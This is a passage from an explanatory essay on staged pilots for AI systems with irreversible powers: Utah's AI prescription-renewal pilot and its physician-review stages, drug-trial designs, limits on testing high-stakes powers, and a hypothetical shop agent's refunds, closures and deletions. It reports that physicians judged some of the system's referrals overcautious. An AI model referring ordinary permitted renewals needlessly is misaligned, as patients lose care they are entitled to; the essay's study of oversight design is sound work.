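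Patients consent, prove their identity and photograph the label of their current medicine. The system checks the prescription against an outside database and asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent tests. It then approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician. The patient or the pharmacist can ask for a physician at any point.

Physicians review the system's decisions in three stages.

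| Stage | Patients | Physicians' review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

In stage one, experts judge the system's proposals, and the system doesn't act alone until patient 251. The agreement lists what the company must measure, including how often the system approves a renewal and how often physicians agree, but it sets no thresholds for moving to the next stage. Either the state or the company can end the pilot at any time for any reason, but no set number of mistakes would end it automatically.

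Utah published results from the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The system referred the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who found the referral appropriate 69% of the time and overcautious the rest. The physician agreed with the system's decision in about 85% of all cases.

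When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. This figure is biased in the system's favor because the second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so a second review could turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. If the first physicians' doubts had arisen purely by chance, with every reviewer independently questioning 9% of renewals, the combined figure would have been over 99%. The second physicians shared about a third of the doubts, so some of those doubts were probably sound.

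The physicians also worked for Doctronic, and they judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered, so they might not have known if it had failed to ask about a symptom. Utah has since begun an independent evaluation. The state's slides for the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, report that clinicians agree with the system as often as they agree with each other, and that the risk in cases of disagreement was generally mild. They also mention that one drug was removed from the list.

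If 250 patients made one request each, the 72% rate would produce about 180 recommended renewals, fewer than one for each drug. A good record on blood pressure pills would be weak evidence about flecainide. Even if none of the 180 was harmful, the rate of harmful renewals could still be as high as 1.7%. The 1,000 patients in stage two would add about 720 renewals, which could lower that bound to 0.33%. But if two physicians continued to share doubts about 3% of renewals, about 22 of the 720 would reach a pharmacy even though both physicians would have wanted to know more first.

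About three months in, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents but did not yet have robust evidence of benefit, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Because a physician was authorising every request, the absence of reported incidents is evidence about the system and its physicians together.

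After seven months the pilot was still in stage one. Fierce Healthcare describes stage two as a check of 10% of cases, which is much looser than the agreement's review of every decision. One of Doctronic's founders said that many referrals had been overcautious and that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. That might help patients, but the physicians would not have reviewed the retuned system, so the count of clean renewals should start again.

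The pilot has drawn opposition from doctors. In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and called for an immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill, and called each such agreement "a controlled test". In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards.

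The reply about physician review is a good defence of stage one but doesn't justify stage two. The agreement also includes no control group, so the pilot can't show whether patients do better or worse than they would with ordinary renewals. Utah could randomly assign patients with stable, routine prescriptions to the system or to a physician, then compare missed doses, side effects and hospital visits. Utah currently relies on Doctronic to report any harm it learns of, but a patient who ends up in hospital may never tell the company.

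Meanwhile, in October, Utah approved three more health pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). The pilots have outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). A draft law published in November would put systems that act before a provider reviews the decision in separate classes from those that only assist. Under the draft, a review counts as meaningful only if a licensed provider has checked what the system produced for that particular patient before the patient receives it (Nonalgorithmic, 2026, *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement*). Stage one would seem to meet that standard, but the later stages would not.

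### What drug trials do differently

Giving a patient a drug cannot be undone, so drug trials have always had to accept some irreversible risk. Researchers manage this risk by starting with a small group. In phase 1, they typically give the drug to 20 to 100 people, mainly to find a safe dose. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients. Phase 3 involves several hundred to about 3,000, who are usually randomly assigned to the new drug or a comparison treatment. Participants consent, and in large trials an independent committee can review interim results and recommend stopping the trial.

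Many cancer trials raise the dose in steps. Three patients receive a dose, and if none has a serious side effect, the next three receive a higher one. If one does, three more patients receive the same dose, and the researchers raise it only if none of those three has a serious side effect. If two or more patients have serious side effects at a dose, the researchers go no higher. A dose that seriously harms 10% of patients passes this test 91% of the time, and one that harms half of them passes 17% of the time. Such small groups can protect later patients from common harms but not from rare ones. Even if none of 3,000 patients had a particular side effect, its true rate could still be one in a thousand, which is why monitoring continues after a drug goes on sale.

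The time between irreversible actions in a trial can matter as much as the number of them. In London in 2006, researchers gave an experimental antibody, TGN1412, to six healthy volunteers only minutes apart, and all six became critically ill within hours. If the researchers had waited a day after the first dose, the other five would have been spared. European regulators now expect researchers to stagger the first doses of a new drug. An AI agent can make a hundred deletions in the time it takes a doctor to give one injection, so a pilot of an agent needs an enforced pause even more.

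Utah's pilot resembles a drug trial in requiring consent and in expanding to larger groups of patients. It differs mainly in having no comparison group and no pass marks set in advance. The path Ngo and colleagues propose for pathology is closer to a drug trial in one respect, because an agent has to meet criteria before it moves to the next stage. Utah's slides list a "clinical trial framework" among the ways the state might regulate medical AI in future.

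The comparison with drug trials has limits. A drug stays the same from one phase to the next, while a supplier can replace an agent's model overnight. Any harm from a drug also falls mostly on the person who takes it, whereas an agent that sends one customer's details to another harms someone who may never have joined the trial.

### Harms too large for a pilot

All these pilots assume that the owner can make the possible loss small enough to accept, but for some actions that isn't possible. An agent that can disconnect a city's power supply could kill people with its first mistake, and limiting it to one disconnection a month wouldn't make that one safe. If society would tolerate such a mistake no more than once in a million uses, it would take about three million uses without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that the agent meets that limit, and no one could responsibly gather that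 evidence through live trials.

The objection succeeds against pilots of such powers, but granting them may still be justifiable on other grounds. Engineers assess a reactor's safety without causing a meltdown. They test its parts, analyse how those parts could fail together, and build physical barriers in case the analysis is wrong. An operator could justify an agent's power to disconnect customers in a similar way, for example by adding a separate device that blocks any of the agent's commands that would affect a hospital. Testers can try that device thousands of times without disconnecting anyone.

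This kind of evidence depends on someone having anticipated what could go wrong, so it is weaker when the agent has more freedom. If a good record on reversible actions is the only evidence that an agent can be trusted with a dangerous power, the operator should withhold that power. Withholding it also carries a risk, because a person may act too slowly in an emergency. Often, though, the operator can divide the power, grant the parts whose worst outcome is tolerable, and leave the rest to people.

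### The shop's refunds, closures and deletions

The owner needs a different design for each of the agent's three powers over money and records.

| Power | Design | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | The agent pays up to €100 alone. Staff approve larger refunds, except for a random tenth of those between €100 and €200 | Mistakes just above the old limit | Mistakes on much larger refunds |
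| Account closures | Each closure waits 24 hours, and existing orders still go out | Mistakes that customers or staff notice within a day | Slower complaints, and whether a closed account really belonged to a fraudster |
| Data deletion | Experts judge every proposal for six months, then a capped pilot covers simple requests | Errors and complaints on simple deletions | Requests that involve recent invoices or open orders |

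Refunds are the easiest irreversible action to test. The shop can afford to lose an occasional €200, so the owner can let the AI system issue a few larger refunds without approval to see how it handles them. If the results are good, the owner can raise the limit again.

If 30 of the 50 monthly deletion requests are simple enough for the pilot and half of those customers consent, 15 will enter it each month. A coin toss sends half of them to staff, so the agent needs more than 13 months to make 100 deletions. Even if it makes no errors in those 100, its error rate could still be 3%, or about 11 wrongful deletions a year among the 360 simple requests. An owner who finds that too many can keep a two-week hold on deletions permanently, since few customers need their data deleted the same day.

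None of this would test what the agent might do with a command that erases the whole database, but the agent doesn't need that command, because each of the shop's 50 monthly requests concerns a single customer. The owner can give the agent a tool that deletes one customer's data at a time, no more than five a day, and has no access to the backups.
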